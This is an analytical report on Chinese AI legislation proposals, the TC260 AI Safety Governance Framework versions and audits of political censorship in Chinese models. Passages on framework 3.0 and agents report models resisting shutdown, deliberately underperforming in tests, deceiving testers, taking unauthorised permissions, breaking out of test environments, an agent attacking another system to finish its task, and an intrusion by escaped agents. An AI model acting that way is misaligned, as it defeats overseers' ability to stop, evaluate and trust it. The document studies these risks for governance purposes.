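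Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence*, translates a commentary by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng that includes the first paragraph of the new Article 20. Under that paragraph, the state supports research on algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The paragraph gives companies no duties and sets no threshold for models.

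Zou values the article because it puts into statute the principle of giving equal weight to development and security, which previously appeared only in lower-ranking rules such as the Interim Measures. This is a modest gain, but it may matter more later because the text refers to AI in general, so a regulator could cite it as a basis for rules on models that have no public users.

### What a scholars' draft is worth

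Only some scholars' drafts shape Chinese laws. Webster and Zhou, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of expert comments, give the example of personal information law. A government office asked a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, to work on a law, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of the draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

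The groups behind the AI law proposals have some access to officials. CASS presented its model law of August 2023 as a reference for legislative work. The seven drafters of the March 2024 proposal include an engineer from CAICT, the state research institute. The Zhejiang University team, which published its first version in autumn 2026, discussed its text with ministries while working on draft local rules for Hangzhou. However, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) records the March 2024 text as neither enacted nor final.

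| | CASS model law 1.0 | March 2024 draft | Zhejiang draft 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms | "negative list"; foundation model | critical AI; foundation model; general-purpose AI | execution ability, cognitive maturity, task impact |
| Trigger for extra duties | a place on the list, or developing a foundation model | designation as critical AI, or developing general-purpose AI | a poor match between system and task, or a high-impact task |
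| Typical duty | a permit before development starts | registration and a yearly risk assessment | an assessment for each version and use |
| Model used only inside a company | covered | uncertain | probably covered |

### The CASS model law: permits and foundation models

The first version, in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), applies to research and development as well as the provision and use of AI. Its main tool is a negative list of AI products and services that a company would need a permit to develop or provide. For products and services not on the list, a provider would only have to file some information within ten working days of launch.

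To get a permit, an applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China, led by a Chinese citizen, with specialist staff for safety and human supervision. After a preliminary check, officials would have 45 days to decide and could extend this by ten days. A company would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risks. This is stricter than the current standard for filed chatbots, under which a company reassesses an updated model itself. A company operating without a permit could be fined up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

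The drafters left the list to a new National AI Office, which would consider a product's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that would result if somebody attacked it, tampered with it or used it illegally. These criteria are better suited to a model that terrorists might steal than to one that its own developers cannot control. Another article partly fills this gap by requiring providers of listed AI to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time.

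Article 43 sets separate duties for developers of foundation models, whether or not the model is on the list. They must manage security risks, help the companies that build on the model to comply, and stop serving those that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development, and publish a social responsibility report every year. The Interim Measures do not require any comparable outside supervision.

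The model law defines AI as "automated systems that operate with a degree of autonomy" but does not define a foundation model. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, takes the term in its usual sense. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, Zhou Hui (2024), the leader of the CASS team, later gave the familiar reason for singling out foundation models, which is that products built on them pass on some of their risks.

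Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the Webster and Zhou collection, considered the draft's division of work between model developers and application builders a major advance on the Interim Measures, which treat both as providers. Chen mainly objected that the draft made no allowance for open-source models, whose authors may lack the money for continuous compliance. CASS then released version 2.0 of the draft. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, included drafters from both the CASS project and the March 2024 group, who discussed whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The journal's editors wrote that most scholars now favoured speeding up AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules.

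### The March 2024 draft: "critical AI"

The second group used a broader category. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, list four kinds of "critical AI": AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, certain foundation models, and anything that other laws add. A foundation model qualifies once it reaches "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use".

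This is the closest that any of the three proposals comes to the Western computing-power thresholds, but it contains no numbers. Officials would identify critical AI and announce the results, and providers would have to register within seven working days of receiving the notice. Developers and providers would need a dedicated security team, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and at least one risk assessment a year. Officials could inspect the systems at random and would organise emergency drills. If critical AI caused damage, the provider would have to pay compensation unless it proved it was not at fault. For other AI, liability would depend on whether the provider had failed in its duties.

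Article 77 adds a rule for general-purpose AI, defined as "AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields". Its developers must keep it safe through technical means, including "value alignment", which refers to techniques that make a system act in line with human values. They must also assess it regularly in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities. The definition has no lower limit, so it arguably covers every leading chatbot. Unlike the Interim Measures, the rule would also bind developers that are not providers.

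The exclusions at the end would undo much of this. The law would not apply to "AI scientific research activities" or to "free and open-source AI". A laboratory might describe the training of an unreleased model as research. The reference to scale of use adds to the doubt, since a model without outside users is used very little. A company such as DeepSeek could publish the weights of its most capable models free of charge and argue that the law did not apply to them. The drafters may not have intended so wide an exemption, because another article protects providers of open-source foundation models from sharing liability for misuse by others, and this protection would be largely redundant if the law did not apply to them.

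### The Zhejiang draft: matching systems to tasks

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads Zhejiang University's institute for digital law, argues in Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that AI's danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliably it judges, and what people ask of it. Sun rejects the idea that danger grows with a system's power. An earlier essay on this theory, *中國人工智能立法* (2026) in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticises treating AI as one uniform object and warns against building a law around a list of risks.

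The draft has 99 articles, down from 174 in the team's first text, and uses three scales:

- **Execution ability** has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. It depends on matters such as the tools a system may use and how long it can run continuously.
- **Cognitive maturity** also has four levels. It covers accuracy, calibrated confidence, recognition of abnormal inputs, and whether people can take over.
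- **Task impact** has three levels. Tasks that affect life and health, personal freedom, major property or public safety, among other things, count as high-impact by presumption.

In Sun's example of medical imaging, an AI system may analyse many scans quickly but reason poorly about a rare disease, so a hospital should not hand difficult cases over to it entirely. If a system performs badly, its owner can move it to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

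Under the draft, a company would assess the match for a particular version, use and environment, and repeat the assessment when the system or task changed. Supervision would run from research and development to retirement, so it could cover a coding agent that a laboratory used only internally. The scheme looks weaker against misuse of knowledge. A model that only answers questions would score low on execution ability even if it contained extensive knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and its official task might be harmless. Officials would have to rely on the task scale or the draft's list of prohibited applications to catch such a model. Sun concedes that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

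Version 2.0 followed on 7 November 2026, with rules for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Cover News's *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (2026) reports that an agent could not widen its own permissions by reinterpreting its task. Transferring money, deleting important data and similar steps with serious consequences would need a person's confirmation or preset limits. The user could halt a task, and the companies involved would then have to stop any further steps under their control. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, says, as an example, that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants may not go on to order and pay.

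Each company in the chain, from the model's provider to the firm that deploys the agent, would be responsible for the part it controls. Users could complain without first finding out which model had failed, because the company that served them would have to accept the complaint.

### One statute or many narrow rules

Supporters of a single statute usually argue first that it would make the rules more coherent. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that China's scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice because they lack a common purpose. According to scholars quoted in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), the Zhejiang draft responds to a similar complaint from companies, which object to duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. A general law could therefore reduce some of the burdens on companies.

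Another argument for a general AI law is its higher legal rank. The lawyer Zeng Lin points out in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that a court can use the Interim Measures to judge how much care a provider owed, but not as a direct basis for deciding a copyright claim. Higher-ranking legislation could settle such questions.

The argument most relevant to severe risks is that the CASS permit, unlike the service-based rules, could at least on paper stop a company before it trains a dangerous model. This is a strong reason to regulate development, though a narrower rule on powerful models could do the same without a general law. Most of the Procuratorate Daily article is about other problems. Its cases include a company that turned a departed employee into a digital worker and an image generator that produced degrading pictures of soldiers.

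Zhi, who works at the same CASS law institute as Wang Yi and Zhou Hui, prefers narrow rules first and a unified law later. Zhi thinks AI's uses are so varied that a statute covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English digest of the Legal Daily interview, calls this "excessive generality". Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible but have no clear end point, so a cautious government could cite them for years.

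Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, want clear safety limits but warn that treating everything as a security problem would harm innovation. They propose a general law with specific rules under it. Mingli Shi, writing in the Webster and Zhou collection, similarly argues that a long or vague negative list could hold back the technology it was supposed to leave unrestricted.

Several experts told Procuratorate Daily about the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the philosophy of technology. A technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, when it is easy to control, and by the time they are clear, control has become expensive. The title of Chen (2026), *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*, refers to the related fear among lawmakers that a law could be obsolete soon after it is enacted.

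AI agents give some support to the fear that a general AI law would quickly become outdated. Neither the CASS text of 2023 nor the March 2024 draft has a specific rule on agents, and the Zhejiang team added one only weeks after releasing version 1.0. But a general duty can still apply to newer products. The CASS requirement that people be able to take over a listed system, for example, would apply to an agent without any change of wording. The early drafts also left the technical threshold to officials instead of fixing it in the text, so a developer could not tell from the law alone whether a model was covered.

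In the planning commission's November statement, Wang Ruomeng promised both the comprehensive law and faster work on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for the technology's whole life cycle, including the period before public release.

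## Catastrophic risk in Chinese guidance, 2024 to 2026

China has no general AI law, and its filing tests focus on content. Chinese authorities have therefore written about catastrophic risk mostly in guidance, above all in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has updated every September since 2024. The Communist Party, industry groups and research laboratories have also published statements about it.

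### Two chapters of the Third Plenum decision

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets the direction of economic reform for years. The resulting decision deals with generative AI and AI *anquan* (safety or security) in separate chapters.

In the chapter on culture, the Central Committee calls for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI. The call is in a paragraph on governing the internet that also covers news, online opinion and the protection of minors. AI *anquan* appears in the chapter on national security, in a paragraph on public safety that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity. At the end of that paragraph, the Committee calls for a stronger cybersecurity system and a system to supervise AI *anquan*.

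The party thus treated generative AI as a matter of information control and grouped AI safety with physical hazards. The Interim Measures fit the culture chapter well, and the security chapter allowed for other kinds of rules. However, the clause on AI *anquan* shares a sentence with cybersecurity, so the Central Committee may have been thinking of hacking and data leaks as much as of AI that escapes human control.

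### Three versions of one framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each time during China's national cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and one of the CAC's technical centres helped draft version 3.0.

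| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | a future ethical risk | a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control | also a flaw in some existing models |
| Weapons misuse | less skill needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | terrorists obtaining weapons knowledge through a model | AI that builds cyberweapons or attacks networks on its own |
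| Open-weight models | open source as a help to the supply chain | flaws that spread to other products; "malicious models" | safeguards that users can remove; no way to repair every copy |
| Words for advanced models | foundation models, AI systems | foundation models, open-source models | foundation large models, advanced models, agents |

**Loss of control.** TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The official English translation describes AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Chinese version is slightly milder, stating only that this cannot be ruled out.

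Version 1.0 had a weak remedy for uncontrollable AI. The table at the end, which matches each risk with technical countermeasures, lists only emergency controls on systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Those controls would not help with a model that got out of control in its developer's own laboratory.

Version 2.0 described a more detailed scenario, in which AI makes an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer note that the proposed countermeasures included circuit breakers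 and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still lists escape from human control among the wider effects of AI on society. It also adds "behaviour that departs from expectations" to its list of models' inherent flaws, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. This category covers models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A text box cites industry reports that a few models have already resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed in tests or broken out of a test environment.

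The document concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust safety evaluations. This weakens two Chinese safeguards. A one-click stop works only if the model does not interfere with it, and a filing test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in testing as it does with customers.

In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding passage in version 3.0 adds risks to "the survival and development of humanity".

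**Weapons misuse.** In Version 1.0, TC260 already wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets and tracing how customers end up using AI systems.

In 2.0, TC260 described the danger as a loss of control over weapons *knowledge*, a phrase that Tsinghua's glossary later adopted. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and military uses). TC260 was particularly concerned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Its main countermeasure was still to exclude sensitive data from training, as it had proposed a year earlier. That does little against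 retrieval, because a model can look up a document that was never in its training data.

The 2026 text has a separate section on cyberattacks. TC260 writes that attackers can now start complex operations with instructions in ordinary language, and could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It also describes a case with no human attacker, in which an agent working on a legitimate task decides to attack another system to finish it. TC260 says this could, in severe cases, cause a large-scale incident without warning. The case falls under both misuse and loss of control, and Chinese and English terms already draw the boundary between those categories differently.

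TC260's Framework 1.0 treated open source mostly as a benefit. It recommended sharing AI technology on open-source terms and developing chips and software jointly, so that China would depend less on foreign suppliers. It also noted that flaws in a foundation model pass to products built on it, but did not connect this risk to releasing models openly.

Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. In it, TC260 warned that open-source foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer find the countermeasure unsatisfying because TC260 only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

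Version 3.0 compares open and closed models. TC260 writes that one company designs a closed model's safeguards, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. It adds that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy already in circulation. China's leading developers mostly publish their weights, so TC260 is being fairly candid about the risks of their approach.

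The criticism of closed models also has some practical basis. The Straits Times reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

In a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said 3.0 draws "red lines" around downloading and using open-source models. These prohibitions are part of a voluntary document, although "red lines" sounds like law.

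**Vocabulary.** The English text of version 1.0 contains neither "frontier AI" nor "large model". It mostly refers to "AI systems" and "models and algorithms", and uses "foundation models" for those that other products build on. Version 3.0 uses *jichu da moxing*, "foundation large model", which combines the Stanford term with the Chinese one. Its passage on cyberattacks also uses *xianjin moxing*, "advanced models", so TC260 could single out the most capable systems without the British term "frontier AI".

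The framework also has a wider scope than the Interim Measures. All three versions address model developers as well as service providers, so the guidance applies before a product has any users.

### A threshold without a number

One proposal in Version 1.0 resembles Western rules on powerful models. TC260 recommended registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries. These systems would need safety protection throughout their life, from design and testing to maintenance.

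A committee under the CAC was therefore willing to consider a trigger based on computing power or ability only a year after the Interim Measures took effect, though it did not propose a number. The Chinese word translated as "reasoning", *tuili*, is also the ordinary technical term for running a trained model, so the drafters may have meant skill at reasoning or the capacity to serve users. The CAC has not added this threshold to its filing rules, which still use the opinion-and-mobilisation test.

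TC260 began grading AI risks in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, the grade depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

TC260 keeps the three factors in 3.0, sets out the grading principles in the first appendix and calls for countermeasures that match the grade. Of the three factors, the level of intelligence is the closest to a Western capability test. An extremely capable model that a company used only for its own research would rank very low on scale of use, so its grade would depend on how much weight an assessor gave to intelligence alone. The definition of critical foundation models in the March 2024 scholars' draft of an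 AI law had the same weakness.

The grades have no legal effect until a regulator adopts them. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 asked sector regulators to adapt the system to their own fields, and that ten days after releasing 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading AI.

### AI that improves itself

The preface to 3.0 contains the strongest warning in the series. TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. The committee calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

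Version 1.0 described uncontrollable AI as a future possibility. The 2026 preface describes AI self-improvement as already under way, and the only question it leaves open is whether people will keep up.

This danger is hard to address with rules on public services, because a company that uses its best model to design the next one may do all the work internally, where the Interim Measures do not apply and no filing is required. The preface does not limit such work or require companies to report it. Its phrase "attention and vigilance" is as vague as the sentence on long-term risks that the filing requirements once contained.

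The opening chapter of 3.0, published in 2026, also calls for active study of shared norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025) quotes an earlier TC260 call for "consensus-based guidelines" on these risks. That call does not appear in 1.0, so it must have entered with 2.0. In 3.0, the call is one clause in a long sentence that begins by naming innovation and development as the first task. However, the word "catastrophic" appears in the framework's statement of principles, where later drafters can cite it.

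### Agents

TC260 gives agents more attention in 3.0 than any other new subject. The framework sorts the risks by how an agent works:

- **Identity and permissions:** an agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its credentials.
- **Reasoning and planning:** it misunderstands the user's intention, or an attacker diverts it to a different goal.
- **Use of tools:** an attacker tampers with a tool or with the data that the tool returns.
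- **Memory:** stored information becomes false, or somebody steals it.

A separate heading covers "embodied" AI, such as robots, whose wrong decisions can injure people. The appendix on agents, an "Agentic AI risk management framework", takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI combined. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) explains the emphasis through an interview with the law scholar Wen Yuheng, who says that agents' actions in virtual space now have physical effects.

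The CAC had begun to address agents earlier in the year, when it issued guidelines jointly with other authorities in May 2026. Under the guidelines, as The Straits Times describes them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

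"Operational loss of control" is probably a narrower idea than the scenario in the 2024 framework. An agent that deletes a company's files because it misread an instruction is operationally out of control, but it is not trying to gain power. Much other Chinese work on agents has the same practical focus. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 2026 report that mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

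The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), the body behind the companies' safety commitments, took a similar approach with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer. AIIA (2026) published a guide for companies and individuals who deploy such agents, with a checklist for installation, use and removal. The guide's three principles are trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risks.

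These practical measures could still help against more serious dangers, because an agent with few permissions and a complete activity log can do less damage, whatever the reason for its behaviour. But the measures depend on a user or company that wants to restrain its agent, and they provide no criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous for a laboratory to develop further.

### Xi Jinping on human control

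In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The Straits Times reports that he also wanted the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks.

These terms match the framework's categories. "Intrinsic" or "inherent" risks come from the technology itself, and "derivative" risks are its wider effects on society. Version 2.0 added the derivative category in 2025, as SESEC explains. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* dates the category to version 1.0, but that version lists only inherent and application risks.

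TC260 had therefore written about derivative risks and loss of control at least ten months before Xi's speech. This suggests that the ideas passed from technical guidance into the speech, though both may draw on earlier party documents. Xi's wording also passed into the guidance, since the section on preventing loss of control in 3.0 ends with almost the same words as Xi's sentence.

A statement by Xi matters more inside the Chinese government than a technical document. Officials quote such statements to justify budgets, research programmes and new rules. Xi's sentence is also general enough to support almost any policy, from a confirmation button in a shopping app to a ban on training certain models.

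### "Frontier" in industry and research

Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 that brought the word "frontier" into domestic industry policy. The AIIA's text commits them to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. "Frontier" here describes a field of research, much as it described fields of use in the 2025 update. The companies did not repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a model that was too risky.

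Researchers went further in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework, according to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse.

The document is meant for developers of general-purpose models and covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. It sets two kinds of threshold. A "red line" is an outcome it defines as unacceptable, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model is approaching one. Both apply to cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

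A developer would use these lines to place a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | strengthen the safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | suspend development, deployment or both |

This approach is much closer to the safety policies of Western laboratories than to a CAC filing. The developer assesses what the model could help someone do or might do on its own, and the duty to stop can apply before release. A model in the red zone would stay there even if it scored 95 per cent for acceptable answers.

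The laboratory has continued to use the framework, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated its risk analysis in February 2026. The paper assesses five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. Biological threats are not among them, although the framework has separate red lines for them. "Uncontrolled AI research" means AI that develops other AI without adequate human supervision, the danger that TC260 described in its preface seven months later.

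State researchers at CAICT, which helps to organise the companies' commitments, have also adopted "frontier risks" as a category. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT divides these risks into "alignment resistance", in which a model resists attempts to make it follow human values, and self-awareness. CAICT's example of self-awareness is AI agents conversing in a non-human language, which is weak evidence of it because computer programs routinely exchange signals that people cannot read.

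According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, CAICT's safety benchmark includes topics such as "appeal for power", but the May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact.

Chinese academics also use the term "frontier AI". In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article in a Chinese journal of international politics, 苏 and 贾 (2025) mention worries that it may bring major risks. They accept the need for international cooperation but criticise proposals to copy nuclear arms control, arguing that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and effects and that a Cold War comparison leaves out every country except the two rivals. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 翁 (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, proposes planning for an AI "Chernobyl" with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and backup systems.

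### Who can be penalised

| Document | Issued by | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision (July 2024) | the party's Central Committee | none for companies; officials answer to the party |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (2024) | TC260 | none |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260 | none |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | TC260 | none |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments (December 2024) | the alliance and its signatories | none in law |
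| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | none |
| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | the CAC with other authorities | none reported |
| Xi's statement on human control (July 2026) | Xi Jinping | none for companies; officials answer to the party |

Of the entries here, the guidelines on agents have the least certain legal force. The Straits Times reports that they "require" developers to act, but it mentions no penalties, and Chinese guidelines rank below departmental rules such as the Interim Measures.

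Companies may have practical reasons to follow 3.0 even though it is voluntary. China Daily quotes Wen as saying that it is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, which regulators may use when they oversee AI products. In the longer Chinese interview that 华侨网 reposted, Wen compares it to a ruler for measuring companies. Officials already use the recommended standard on generative AI services as a benchmark when they judge filings.

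Other laws still apply. If a company's agent broke into somebody else's computer, the authorities could use the Cybersecurity Law or the criminal law without relying on the framework, but only after the damage had occurred.

### Priorities, diplomacy and binding rules

There is reasonable evidence that Chinese officials take catastrophic risk more seriously than they did in 2023. TC260 has twice expanded its treatment of loss of control and moved part of it from future ethics to existing technology. Xi has taken up the subject, and the CAC has issued guidelines on agents. When 2.0 came out, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily.

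Their priorities may not have changed. In 1.0 TC260 told readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and in 3.0 development is still the first task. The list of serious dangers in 3.0 still includes foreign export controls on chips and software, which have little to do with AI escaping control. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in rhetoric and practice, and that the emphasis on content control was unlikely to change. The longer list of dangers in 3.0 is consistent with that judgment, because the government can add a risk to a list without giving it priority.

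Some of the language is clearly meant for foreigners. TC260 publishes the framework in Chinese and English, and wrote version 1.0 partly to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented version 2.0 to English-speaking readers of the official *Science and Technology Daily* as a basis for international cooperation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, told *China Daily* that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms.

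The timing of 3.0 is at most weak support for the same view of TC260's motives, because TC260 has published every version in the same week of September. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) covered the release under a headline about what it revealed "before Xi meets Trump".

Diplomacy does not explain the content very well either. When China's safety association presented its proposals in Paris in 2025, the strongest wording on thresholds appeared only in English. By contrast, the warnings in version 3.0 about self-improvement, catastrophic risk and human survival are all in the Chinese text. Chinese researchers also discuss such dangers in journals that few foreigners read. Sheehan and Singer judge that 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, because TC260 released it at a domestic event and had already used 1.0 to plan new standards. Within four months of publishing 1.0, the committee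 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it.

The evidence best supports the view that concern about catastrophic risk is real but has not yet led to binding rules. The parts of the framework close to the CAC's existing work became enforceable fastest. In 2024 TC260 recommended clear labels on AI-generated content, and these were compulsory by September 2025. In the same document it recommended registering systems above a threshold of computing or reasoning capacity, but no binding rule has followed.

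Part of the delay may be technical, because officials can check a label in seconds, whereas testing for deception or dangerous biological knowledge requires scarce expertise and can give misleading results. In Geopolitechs's more political explanation, the CAC became cautious about new binding law after its rules on generative AI and used TC260's annual updates to keep its influence.

The officials behind 3.0 want to make it more practical. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research describes a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC technical centre that helped draft 3.0, told the same programme that China still lacked routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

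## What tests of Chinese models show about the effects of the rules

Chinese officials set pass marks for political and social content and left weapons, hacking and loss of control to voluntary guidance. If the rules shaped the models, Chinese models should be strict about Chinese politics and comparatively lax about severe misuse. Test results that researchers and governments published in 2025 and 2026 broadly fit that pattern, but they also fit other explanations, because Chinese models tend to differ from American ones in their training text, their developers' budgets and how they are released.

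### Questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published by Pan and Xu in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, is the most detailed peer-reviewed audit. Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (versions of Llama and GPT). They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each question 100 times, in Chinese and, except for Ernie Bot, in English.

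When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship but accept that some may be ordinary hallucinations.

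They also checked whether Chinese training text could explain the whole gap. If it did, a model should behave far worse in Chinese than in English. Models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and foreign models. That gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which a general lack of skill or money would not explain.

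Their software counted short answers with phrases such as "sorry" or "I do not know" as refusals, so it could also count answers from models that really did not know. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of models' answers about political figures, found the same problem. There, models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. However, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, which Chinese content rules do not obviously explain.

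The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether Chinese models agree with the Communist Party's talking points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In an earlier CAISI test, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading party talking points in 12 per cent of Chinese answers and 5 per cent of English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI expanded its question set between the two tests, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

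### Requests to organise people

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models respond differently to opinion and mobilisation, the two halves of China's filing test. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. A request might mention Beijing and Shanghai in one version, Washington and Atlanta in another, and two invented towns in the third.

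| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Refused, invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
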